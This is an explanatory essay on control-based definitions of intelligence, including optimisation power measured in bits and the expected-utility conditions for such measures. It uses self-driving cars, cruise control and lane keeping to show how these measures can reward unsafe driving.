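# Intelligence as control of the future, and what it says about self-driving cars and other autonomous systems

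## What it means to define intelligence as control of the future

Under a control-based definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it can bring about future states that rank high by some goal. Such definitions come from control engineering, artificial intelligence and writing on the dangers of advanced AI. They apply equally to people, animals and machines because they refer to what a system does to the world, not how it thinks. Self-driving cars are a convenient test because they have destinations that anyone can check and move among people whom their mistakes can injure. They also make it hard to avoid the practical question of whether a system's skill at reaching its goal is any evidence that it is safe.

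### The common form

Most of these definitions share a skeleton. There is a set of states that the world might be in, and a set of actions open to the system. A goal ranks the states or, in the simplest case, picks out a target set, the states that count as success. A baseline gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the system did nothing or acted at random. Finally there is a period, T, over which someone judges the effect. If G is the target set and s_T is the state of the world at time T, the system's effect is the gap between two probabilities:

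P(s_T ∈ G | the system acts) and P(s_T ∈ G | baseline).

Suppose a driver has half an hour to take a parcel to a shop across town. The driver gets there in time in 95 of 100 attempts, while a van that turned at random at every junction might do so once in 500. Authors differ over how to turn that gap into a score. Optimisation power, for example, expresses it in bits.

Each part of the definition can change how a system is judged. Without a baseline, a tram gets credit for what its rails do. A driver who saves two minutes by ruining the brakes looks better than a gentler driver when judged after thirty minutes, but may look worse over a year. If the target set changes from "parcel at the shop" to "parcel at the shop and nobody hurt", the same drive can go from success to failure.

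### From Ashby to the control quotient

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, worked out much of the groundwork in the 1940s and 1950s within cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. For Ashby, a regulator succeeds when it keeps certain essential variables, such as body temperature, within limits while the environment disturbs them. His law of requisite variety describes a limit on how well any regulator can do this. If there are D kinds of disturbance and the regulator has R responses, and if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, then there must be at least D/R different outcomes. For example, a car that meets nine strengths of crosswind with only three positions of the steering wheel will end up in at least three different places across its lane. Ashby also suggested treating intellectual power as a power of appropriate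 selection, which means picking the few useful actions out of the many possible ones.

James Albus, who built robot control systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined intelligence in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment (Albus, 1991). An action is appropriate if it makes the system more likely to achieve subgoals that support its ultimate goal. For a driver, one such subgoal is getting into the correct lane before a junction.

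Albus made the definition broad deliberately. He wanted one scale that ran from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible, and from an insect to Einstein, with a spot-welding robot and a duck landing in a high wind in between. A system needs only to sense its environment, make decisions and control its actions to be on the scale. It doesn't have to learn, since many creatures act intelligently on instinct. A system moves higher through more computing power, better algorithms, and the information and values in its memory.

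Albus placed both the ultimate goal and the criteria of success outside the system. Designers, programmers and operators set them for machines, and natural selection sets them for animals. An engineer could therefore make the same car count as more or less intelligent by rewriting the criteria. For example, a controller that does well on punctuality may do badly once the operator adds distance from cyclists as a criterion. The definition also does not specify whether an action must increase the probability of success compared with inaction, chance or the next best action.

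In the engineering literature, Riekki and Mämmelä (2021) give a second definition alongside Albus's in *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World*. It defines intelligence as a system's ability to control its environment divided by its tendency to be controlled by that environment. They credit it to *Beyond Information* (1992), a book by the biologist Tom Stonier. The definition has some appeal for driving, since a car that holds its lane in a gust scores higher than a van that the same gust pushes over the line.

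Neither half of the fraction has a unit or includes a goal. A runaway lorry goes through fences and parked cars, and very little around it deflects it, so its quotient should be high. Taken literally, the quotient measures influence. Riekki and Mämmelä liked it because it stresses control, and they relied on humans to supply the goals.

### Prediction, steering and the open destination

A more recent version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence with an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. They likewise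 define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting what the system will observe and steering towards the outcomes it favours.

Prediction, they argue, has an objective measure. Take a driver who believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the pedestrian at the kerb will wait. One obvious scheme would pay the driver whatever probability he had put on the thing that then happened. That scheme rewards exaggeration. Announcing 100 per cent earns 0.8 on average, while honestly announcing 80 per cent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement works through the same numbers and prints 0.64, having dropped the second term; the point survives.) Paying the logarithm of the probability removes the temptation. The average score for announcing q is then

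0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q),

which peaks at exactly q = 0.8, and a forecaster who announces 100 per cent and turns out wrong loses without limit. Other scoring rules also reward honesty. The logarithm has a further advantage, which the supplement claims for it alone: since the log of a product is the sum of the logs, it makes no difference whether the examiner treats "will he wait, and will the light stay green?" as one question or two.

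Two good predictors with the same information will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to check their forecasts against. Skill at steering, however, does not determine the goal, so two good steerers may pursue different ones. Generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, and a footnote in the supplement gives the example of an instructor who can teach someone to drive wherever the pupil wants to go.

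Yudkowsky and Soares support the split with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from 1940s decision theory. Roughly, an agent whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The agent's beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate, but the theorem does not restrict which outcomes the ranking favours. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together, and his version does not restrict the ranking either.

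They conclude from this that more data and computing power will tend to correct a system's wrong predictions but will not by themselves correct its aim. They do not claim that a machine has separate modules for prediction and steering. Good prediction often takes experiments, and running an experiment takes planning, which is steering.

A passenger chooses a car's destination, but that doesn't settle how much risk the car may impose on other people to save a minute. A driving system could forecast a pedestrian's next step better than any human and still pass too close for most pedestrians to accept. Agreement among good predictors is also limited, because a high average score over millions of ordinary seconds can hide poor forecasts for the one second in which a child runs out from behind a van.

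### A rival that starts from prediction

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) of the University of Tokyo proposed a definition centered on prediction: intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen reached this definition after comparing six existing kinds, and the objection to those based on reward is largely about when to score an agent. Scoring at every step favors greedy agents, although most people think it cleverer to wait for a larger reward, while scoring only the final result makes it impossible to tell foresight from luck.

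The same complaint applies to control-based definitions, since they also depend on outcomes over a chosen period. Repeated trials address most of the worry about luck. One arrival proves little, but a driver who arrives 95 times in 100, from different starting points and through different traffic, is not lucky. Alex Flint's account of optimising systems relies on this kind of robustness, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence captures it by summing over many environments. The objection about the period is harder to answer, because someone still has to choose it.

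Chen does not think prediction is enough for intelligence, because a weather forecasting system predicts and few people would call it intelligent. The second half of the definition is therefore gainability, Chen's term for the capacity to reach beneficial outcomes through prediction. Chen also separates spontaneous prediction, such as planning ahead, from the reactive kind that makes a person jump clear of a truck, and considers current AI mostly reactive. That description fits an image classifier better than a driving system that compares several possible futures before each manoeuvre.

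Chen's definition makes intelligence harder to measure. artint.info's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, judges an agent solely by how it acts, so two agents with the same effect in the world are equally good. Under Chen's definition, they may differ if only one of them foresaw the effect, and an examiner would have to look inside them to find out. The word "benefit" in the definition also doesn't settle what an agent should aim for. A driverless taxi has no obvious interests of its own, so somebody must decide whether to count the benefit to the passenger, the operator or the cyclist alongside. Chen accepts that the notion is partly subjective. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that prediction "is necessary, but it is not sufficient." He argues that an agent can use a model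 of the world to predict what might happen, but not to decide what it should do.

### Intelligence, autonomy and power

Engineers often write "autonomous" where others would write "intelligent". *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (Antsaklis and Rahnama, 2018) defines autonomy as the ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties. A system that copes with more uncertainty has more autonomy, so an adaptive controller, which retunes itself when conditions change, has more than a controller with fixed settings. Intelligence is then a means to autonomy, essential for a high degree of it but needed little or not at all for a low degree. The distinction between autonomy and intelligence is less sharp than this suggests. The paper's appendix, which reproduces findings of a 1993 task force on intelligent control, describes an intelligent system in almost exactly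 Albus's words.

*Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) defines autonomy differently, as operation by internal rules without outside control, and reserves "agency" for interpreting and adapting goals. Basic cruise control ranks lowest on its scale of agency.

A driverless shuttle train on its own fenced track shows how much these senses differ. Nobody drives it, so for Yu and colleagues it would be highly autonomous. But the fence removes most of the uncertainty, so for Antsaklis and Rahnama it would have rather little autonomy. A navigation program that directs a human driver around a closed motorway is an opposite case, because it uses some intelligence to choose the route but has no control over the wheels.

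Intelligence also differs from power, which is the range of outcomes a system can bring about, however well or badly it chooses among them. Sifakis separates an agent's capabilities, such as how hard a car can brake, from its competencies, such as predicting what other vehicles will do, and both from its authority. A police car may order other vehicles to stop, so it can bring about outcomes that a taxi with identical software cannot. Better brakes would also widen the range of outcomes either car can achieve. Both advantages would raise a control-based score with no change in the reasoning, so a fair comparison of intelligence has to hold capabilities and authority fixed.

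A self-driving car only partly determines its own future. Sifakis calls an action controllable if the agent chooses it and uncontrollable if the environment imposes it. The car controls its speed and steering but not other vehicles, pedestrians or the weather, much as a chess player does not control the opponent's moves. For a car, control of the future means choosing its actions well given the range of ways its surroundings might respond. It cannot prevent a child from running into the road, but it can pass a row of parked vans at half the speed, which cuts its braking distance to a quarter because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

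### Safety, reliability and the levels of automation

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A car that slows beside parked vans in case a child steps out is safer than one that does not, even on days when no child appears. A regulator or the public has to judge which risks are unacceptable. Sifakis treats safety as an invariant goal, a condition that must hold at every moment, and arrival as a transient goal, which the car needs to reach only once. His example of an invariant, that the car must never collide with anything, is stricter than the definition above. Even a car stopped at a red light cannot always prevent another driver from hitting it.

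Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required for a stated time under stated conditions. If an emergency brake works on 9,990 of 10,000 uses on wet asphalt, its estimated reliability in those conditions is 99.9 per cent per use. A system can have either reliability or safety without the other. A car that fails to start one morning in five is unreliable, but it harms nobody while parked. A car that keeps to its timetable every day by brushing past cyclists is unsafe, but it still counts as reliable if its operator requires only that it keep to the timetable.

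For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis asks for failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours, which he considers currently out of reach for AI components. A thousand cars driving day and night would take more than eleven years to accumulate that many hours, so road testing alone is a slow way to confirm such a rate.

The levels of driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International maintains, describe how a human and a car divide the work.

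| Level | Division of the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the car may warn or step in for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The car handles either steering or speed, and the human does the rest | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2 | The car handles both while the human watches the road | Adaptive cruise control together with lane centring |
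| 3 | The car does the whole task in some conditions; the human takes over on request | A traffic-jam system that lets the driver look away |
| 4 | The car does the whole task in some conditions and needs no human to take over | A driverless taxi within one city |
| 5 | The car does the whole task wherever a human could drive | A car that could take any passable road in the country, in any weather a human could manage |

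In the strict sense, only systems at Level 3 or above are automated driving systems, because systems at lower levels don't do the whole task of driving for a sustained time. A higher level doesn't mean that a system is more intelligent or safer. For example, a Level 4 shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace may need much less skill than a Level 2 system on a crowded motorway.

The shuttle is feasible because of its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. A driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, without snow. The domain defines the "stated conditions" in any claim about the taxi's reliability, and it reduces the uncertainties the software has to handle. When snow begins to fall, the reliability figures from dry streets no longer apply, and a Level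 4 taxi has to find somewhere safe to stop.

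## A driver on the way to the airport: steering measured in bits

In October 2008 Yudkowsky described a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives him to the airport. At each junction the visitor can't tell whether his friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident that the car will end up at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and had to take a different route.

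The visitor knows how the trip will end but almost nothing about its middle. Most forecasts aren't like this. An astronomer who can say where Mars will be in a year can also say where it will be next Tuesday. The visitor is confident because his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. Yudkowsky found the same pattern in chess. He couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's next move any better than a lesser grandmaster's, but he expected Kasparov to win a game between the two. That expectation was the testable part of calling Kasparov the better player.

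Some readers replied that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole, and nobody thinks gravity is clever. But someone who knew the chance of a left or right bounce at every bumper could work out where the ball finishes without ever thinking of the hole as a goal. A list of how often the friend turns left would not lead anyone to the airport. The friend may also drive away from the airport to reach a motorway entrance, whereas water never climbs a small hill to run down a bigger one. (A thermostat is a harder case than a pinball, since it corrects for disturbances.)

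### From turns to bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned the idea into a number. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure of how large the space of outcomes is, which can be a simple count. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, divides by the total, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. With a baseline that gives each outcome a probability, the optimisation power of an outcome x is

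OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x | baseline).

Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits of steering, because only a quarter of the outcomes (two of the eight) are at least that good. Each additional bit means that this fraction is half as large.

Suppose the trip to the airport has ten junctions with three choices at each, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. If 12 of them reach the airport, a driver who chose every turn at random would get there about once in 4,921 trips, so arriving takes about 12.3 bits of steering (log₂(59,049/12)). Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits for independent tasks add up, so an equally hard drive home brings the total to 24.5 bits.

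The bits also measure evidence that the driver is good. If a good driver always arrives and a random one arrives once in 4,921 trips, a single arrival multiplies the odds in favour of the good driver by 4,921. One commenter on the post objected that this calculation, like a p-value, groups the result that occurred with every better result that didn't. If any optimiser that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there was no optimiser.

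The measure can also be gamed, because any route scores 15.8 bits if someone declares afterwards that it was the goal. Yudkowsky guards against this by asking whether talk of a goal shortens the full description of what happened. Specifying one route among 59,049 takes 15.8 bits, so calling that route the goal saves nothing. "He wants to get to the airport" takes few bits to state, and it also helps shorten the description of later trips.

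### What an average hides

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott, 2023) extends the measure from outcomes to actions. It defines the optimisation power of an action as the average of OP(x) over the outcomes the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

A driver who reaches the airport on 99 trips and has a fatal crash on the hundredth averages 0.99 × 12.3, or about 12.2 bits. The crash scores −log₂ 1 = 0 bits because every possible outcome is at least as good. A driver who never crashes averages 12.3 bits. Cutting the rate of fatal crashes from one in a hundred trips to one in ten thousand adds about an eighth of a bit, and real fatal crashes are already so rare that they would barely affect the average.

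The score can't go below zero, so a death lowers the driver's score no more than a wrong turn does. If the hundredth trip had ended harmlessly at a shopping centre, the average would still have been about 12.1 bits, as long as the random driver hardly ever crashes.

The problem is worse if the passenger prefers the six fastest of the 12 good routes. Taking one of those is then worth log₂(59,049/6), or 13.3 bits. A driver who always takes a fast route but has a fatal crash every hundredth trip averages 13.1 bits, while one who takes a slower route and never crashes gets 12.3, so choosing a driver by this measure would mean choosing the one who has fatal crashes.

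A defender can answer that the fault lies in the ranking, which should cover whole runs of trips and place every run of a hundred trips that includes a fatal crash below every run that doesn't. If a random driver has such a crash in half of all runs, then at least half of the baseline runs are better than 99 arrivals and a death, and the reckless driver's run scores at most 1 bit. This works only because someone has already written the value of a life into the ranking.

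### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* how this quantity differed from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with bits in any single domain. His full definition, which he defended the next day, was efficient cross-domain optimisation.

"Efficient" means that the achievement is divided by the resources used. "Cross-domain" means that the system can do this in many kinds of situation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, while Kasparov could in principle have won by physically disabling the computer. Evolution is broad, since it produced both bees and beavers, but it is very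 inefficient because it tests designs by letting organisms live and die. If a flood closes the airport road, a narrow driver stops at the barrier, while a broader one parks at the nearest station and puts the passenger on a train.

The case for counting resources came up again in the discussion of Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). A critic pointed out that a program which tries every possibility gets the maximum score, although it has no insight. The reply was that the score applies to a whole system with a deadline. A driver who tried the 59,049 routes one by one, at half an hour each, would need about 4,500 attempts on average, or three months of nonstop driving, and would score nothing for today's flight. This answers the objection for a car on the road, but a computer can check all the routes on a map in a moment, and then scores the same 12.3 bits for arriving as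 a driver who understands the city.

Another commenter there compared subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If the two problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to be right in each, a correct answer to either counts for the same number of bits, even though a pocket calculator can do the subtraction. Yudkowsky accepted the general point. The bits measure how small the target is, but how hard it is to find depends on who is searching.

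Hanson didn't think dividing by resources would fix this. He proposed a production function, the economist's formula for how output depends on each input, which would show how much more a system achieves when one input rises and the rest stay fixed. Take a hatchback that reaches the airport in 40 minutes on 2 litres of fuel and a sports car that does it in 30 minutes on 4. The hatchback achieves 6.1 bits per litre against the sports car's 3.1, but the sports car achieves 0.41 bits per minute against the hatchback's 0.31. Which driver counts as more intelligent therefore depends on the resource chosen. Division can also give odd rankings. A phone that reasoned like an eight-year-old would rank above a supercomputer that reasoned like a nine-year-old but used a thousand times the computing power.

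Yudkowsky replied that economists can measure output because markets price it, whereas it is much harder to put a figure on a scientific hypothesis or a rescue plan. Creative minds also tend to find ways to the goal that skip the intermediate steps in the production diagram. These objections are fair for inventors, but Hanson's version seems much more usable for cars, since an engineer can hold the vehicle and the route fixed and vary the software. Neither version has a rule for counting domains, so it remains open whether driving in snow is a new one. Both also count only the resources that the assessor chooses to include. A driver who saves two minutes by making cyclists brake looks more efficient if the assessor leaves out the effect on the cyclists.

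### The missing driver

Yudkowsky's measure compares an outcome with what would have happened "in the absence of optimization", so the score depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened. Arrival scores 12.3 bits against random turning, 1 bit against a stranger who follows the signs and gets there half the time, and 0.07 bits against a local taxi driver who succeeds on 95 trips in 100. The score is infinite against a parked car, which never arrives.

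Yudkowsky used this to explain why people often said that AI had made no progress. They took human common sense as the baseline without noticing, so they gave no credit to a program that did something difficult for a snail or a chimpanzee.

A related problem with counting is that the score depends on which possibilities one counts. If the 59,049 routes end in only 400 different places, and one counts places instead of routes, reaching the airport is worth 8.6 bits. A machine whose goal is to print the smallest whole number it can will print 0, which is worth 33 bits if its printer can handle ten digits and 66 if it can handle twenty. A commenter complained to Yudkowsky that the figure mostly reflected the size of the problem space. MacDermott avoids this by using default probabilities instead of a count, so it no longer matters how finely one divides up the failures. But the result then depends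 entirely on the baseline probabilities.

This measure depends on whose probabilities we use. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* argues that a good enough predictor is never surprised. Astronomers may know years ahead that an asteroid will hit, and a sufficiently powerful mind would have expected Elon Musk's companies to succeed. If optimisation means pushing the world into improbable states, it seems to disappear as the observer learns more.

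The researcher Alex Altair, replying to similar doubts under MacDermott's post, said that this misreads the measure. It measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was present, so learning about the driver doesn't reduce the driver's score. His critic still objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that working out how likely a taco is by default in each place is most of what a measure of difficulty was supposed to do.

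Abram Demski argued in *Meaning & Agency* (2023) that the problem lies in removing the driver. If the visitor samples from his actual beliefs, the car takes unpredictable turns but still reaches the airport, because he believes in his friend's skill. To get a baseline of random turns, he has to forget the friend while keeping everything else he knows about the city, so he must already have identified the agent whose power he wants to measure. Altair's answer was that people do this well enough in practice, as when they admire a competent friend by imagining what a typical person would have done.

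Demski's alternative does not need the removal, so it can use the observer's real beliefs. Alice regards Bob as optimising for a goal if, after learning his choice, she would make the same choice herself to achieve that goal. A passenger who sees his friend turn left, and would now turn left himself if he were driving, is treating the friend as an agent in this sense. But this test mostly gives a yes or a no, while Yudkowsky's measure gives a number. One can still partly rank two advisers by asking whose choice Alice would follow even after hearing the other's. Altair objected that children are plainly agents, even to adults who do everything better than they do. Demski thought that children surprise adults often enough in pursuit of their own goals, and that one could otherwise judge them from the standpoint of a more limited observer.

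*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objected on more practical grounds that Yudkowsky's definition was ordinary Bayesian inference applied to a vague idea, and that nobody could use it to track the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky had conceded part of this from the start. He didn't expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

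### Faster cars and minds that cannot act

Suppose the passenger ranks outcomes by arrival time, and the friend takes the slowest of the 12 good routes in an old van. All 12 get there at least as early, so the trip scores 12.3 bits. The next day the friend makes the same turns in a faster car and arrives as early as the van would have on its single best route. Measured against the same baseline, a van that turns at random, this trip scores 15.8 bits. The extra 3.6 bits come entirely from the faster car, because the friend made the same decisions both days.

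This is acceptable if the aim is to measure impact, since a dim king does get more of what he wants than a brilliant peasant. But a fair comparison of intelligence holds the vehicle fixed, as with better brakes. Both trips score 12.3 bits when measured against random turns in the same vehicle.

A version of this repair draws the line at the brain. It compares the signals that a brain sends with all the others it could have sent, and scores the choice as

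(expected utility of the chosen action − average over the available actions) / standard deviation over the available actions.

Under this formula, paralysed arms don't lower a person's score, because no signal from the brain would have raised them. A prisoner doesn't become less intelligent by being locked in a cell either. But the result depends on where the line between mind and body falls. Brain damage that paralyses an arm lowers the score, while nerve damage in the arm that causes the same paralysis does not. With a self-driving car, an engineer would have to decide whether the cameras belong to the mind or to the body. If they belong to the mind, a sharper lens makes the car more intelligent.

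If intelligence is control of the future, a mind with no way to act seems to have none. One reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody moved its pieces. Another asked how anyone could tell a Deep Blue without outputs from a heavy metal box. That is a good point about evidence, but a person who can't speak or move may still be thinking. The natural fix is to score a system by what it would bring about if somebody connected it to controls. This also covers a program that only gives advice and leaves the goal to its user.

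The same weakness appears in a system that can act but does not. A driverless taxi that forecasts ice on the airport bridge and therefore stays parked scores close to zero for arrival, however good its forecast. It gets credit for staying parked only if the target set includes everyone getting home unhurt.

### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. Armstrong had complained that an AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to hit than the human one but only slightly better, which would give little reason to fear the AI. One reply was that such a problem leaves little room for improvement, and that the measure correctly reflects how rare the solution is.

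The omission is more serious for safety. A trip might have three outcomes, equally likely under the baseline, with utilities of 0 for a crash, 3 for arriving late and 4 for arriving on time. A driver who is always late has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A driver who crashes on half his trips and arrives on time on the rest has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits. Lowering the utility of a crash from 0 to minus a million would leave both scores unchanged.

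MacDermott and his collaborators therefore looked for a measure that used utilities. The difficulty is that utilities, like temperatures in Celsius, have no natural zero or unit, so the score should stay the same if someone doubles them all or adds 100 to each. They tried measuring every outcome from the worst one, and asking what share of the default expected utility above that floor comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This makes the score depend on disasters that cannot happen. Let arrival be worth 10 and ending up elsewhere 0. All the utility above the floor then comes from arriving, the share is 1, and arrival scores 0 bits. Now add an alien invasion to the list, with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero. The share drops to about 12/59,049 and arrival scores 12.3 bits. (MacDermott wrote that such an addition could push the score arbitrarily low.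 By the formula it climbs to Yudkowsky's figure instead, but the complaint stands.)

They also examined a proposal by John Wentworth, who converts utilities into a probability distribution so that maximising expected utility becomes the same task as shortening a description. The bits in his proposal are just the utilities renamed, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

In August 2023 they set down formally what they wanted from a measure that takes a baseline, an action's distribution of outcomes and a utility function:

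- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities make small changes in the score.
- Scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero: an action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: if a driver chooses between two plans by tossing a coin, the score is the average of the scores for the two plans.

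They also informally wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", meaning that it should provide information that expected utility doesn't, and that an imaginary alien invasion shouldn't affect it. Yudkowsky's original measure meets the scaling, translation and convex-linearity conditions but fails the other three.

The six formal conditions leave very little room. Convex-linearity means that each outcome has a fixed score of its own, which one averages to get the score of an action. By strict monotonicity, those averages have to put all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. It follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that only a shifted and rescaled copy of the utility function can do this, and the zero condition then fixes the shift. For the airport trip, what remains is something like

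(expected utility with the driver − expected utility under the baseline) / (utility of arrival − utility of a fatal crash).

This is just expected utility on a fixed scale, so it doesn't meet the hope for something interesting. MacDermott and his collaborators called the result moderately strong evidence but left open the possibility that a cleverer choice of scale would be informative.

The dull formula does at least penalise the crash. If arrival is worth 0, a wrong destination −1 and a fatal crash −10,000, and the random driver gets lost but never crashes, then the random driver's expected utility is about −1. The driver with 99 arrivals and one fatal crash averages −100 and scores about −0.01, which is worse than turning at random. Yudkowsky's measure gave that driver 12.1 bits. MacDermott and his collaborators conceded that utility functions might already be the right measure of optimisation.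 Altair thinks a ranking is enough for optimisation in general, and that only agents need utilities, because they must choose between gambles. On that view a self-driving car needs utilities, since every overtaking manoeuvre is a gamble.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. His proposal begins with a measure of disturbance that has nothing to do with goals, and credits an action with the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have achieved a result at least as good. For disturbance it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one probability distribution is from another:

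OP⁺ = the minimum of Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/p′(x)) over all distributions p′ at least as good as the action's,

where p is the baseline. Wasted motion earns nothing, because a smaller disturbance would have done as well. If the action makes things worse, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would bring the result back up to the baseline. With the utilities above, the driver with the fatal crash gets about −0.05 bits.

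Reliability affects the score differently under the proposal than under Yudkowsky's average. A driver who ends up harmlessly in the wrong place once in a hundred trips scores 6.6 bits, and one who does so once in ten thousand scores 13.3. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 3.3 bits, and a driver who never failed would have an infinite score.

The drawback appears when someone tries to combine scores. If half of a fleet fails once in a hundred trips and the other half once in ten thousand, averaging the two scores gives 10 bits. But the fleet as a whole fails about once in 200 trips, and Garrabrant's measure gives it 7.6 bits, close to the score of its worse half. A regulator arguably ought to see the fleet this way. But a single drive to the airport then has no score of its own. The assessor needs the full distribution of outcomes, and the rare failures that count for most take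 the longest to observe.

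## Thermostats, cruise control and lane keeping: which controllers count as intelligent

The airport example, in which a visitor can predict where a drive will end but none of its turns, comes from Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Richard Kennaway, a commenter who knew control theory, replied that there was nothing strange about this. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people and computers are in the room. Yet a thermostat isn't intelligent, and how it works is well understood.

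Kennaway thought the driver and Kasparov were examples of the same thing. In both cases, the actions change with the circumstances but the result stays the same, because something chooses each action for its effect on the result. When an outcome stays steady while the actions vary, one can infer, without examining the system's internal workings, that it is a control system.

Yudkowsky partly allowed for this in *Belief in Intelligence*, where he called "intelligence" too narrow a word for such situations and preferred "optimization process", which also covers natural selection. So the thermostat doesn't refute him, but it does show that we can't infer intelligence from a predictable end reached by unpredictable means. Anyone who defines intelligence as control of the future has to count the thermostat as intelligent or give a reason for excluding it.

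### Cruise control on a hill

Cruise control regulates a car's speed the way a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. A sensor measures the speed, and the controller subtracts it from the speed the driver has set to get the error. The controller opens the throttle in proportion to the error, the car speeds up, and the sensor measures again, many times a second.

Suppose a car needs 30 per cent throttle to hold 100 km/h on the flat, and the controller follows the rule

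throttle = 30 + 5 × error,

with the throttle in per cent and the error in km/h. Suppose also that each extra per cent of throttle is worth 1 km/h. The car now meets a hill that would slow it to 70 km/h if the throttle stayed where it was. As the speed drops, the error grows and the throttle opens. The car settles at 95 km/h, where an error of 5 adds 25 per cent of throttle and so recovers 25 of the lost 30 km/h. It can't get back to 100 under this rule, because the error there would be zero and the throttle would return to 30 per cent, which isn't enough for the hill.

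Engineers remove the remaining error by adding a term that accumulates past errors:

throttle = 30 + 5 × error + K × (the sum of all errors so far),

where K is a small positive number. The sum keeps growing as long as the car is below 100 km/h, and stops only when the error reaches zero, in this case at 60 per cent throttle. Nothing in the controller represents a hill. A headwind or a trailer would produce the same correction.

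The controller holds the measurement steady. If the sensor reads 10 km/h too low, the car will travel at 110 while the controller registers 100. Kennaway later set puzzles about this. A candle next to a thermostat makes the room colder, because the heating stays off until the air around the thermostat has cooled to 20°C. And if a driver presses the brake while a faulty cruise control stays engaged, the throttle opens further and the speed stays the same until something breaks.

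### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimising systems by this kind of recovery. An optimising system tends to move from any state in a large set, its basin of attraction, to a small target set of states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still reach the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if a value were overwritten like this.

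The definition applies to a whole physical system, which for cruise control includes the car, the road, the air and the electronics. The target set might be all speeds within 1 km/h of 100. The basin consists of the speeds and slopes from which the car returns to the set speed. Optimisation power measures how improbable the result is, whereas Flint looks at whether the system recovers. A throttle jammed in the right position also holds 100 km/h on a flat road, but the car's speed changes when it reaches a hill.

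Besides robustness, Flint asks whether the part of a system that does the optimising can be separated from the part it acts on, and whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. A driver can change the target of cruise control by pressing a button to raise the set speed by 5 km/h, but changing where a rolling ball comes to rest in a valley would require digging a new lowest point.

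Lane keeping works on the same principle as cruise control. A camera finds the painted lines, software estimates the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane, and a motor turns the steering to reduce both. The table compares basic versions of the two systems.

| Disturbance | Cruise control | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Recovers until the throttle is fully open or fully closed | A climb has little effect; a road that tilts sideways pulls the car off centre until the steering compensates |
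| Gust | Recovers from a headwind; does nothing about a side wind | Steers back to the centre, up to the limit of the steering motor |
| Faded lane marking | No effect | Loses its measurement, and may drift, follow some other line or hand over to the driver |
| Stopped lorry | Holds the speed until the impact | Holds the lane until the impact |

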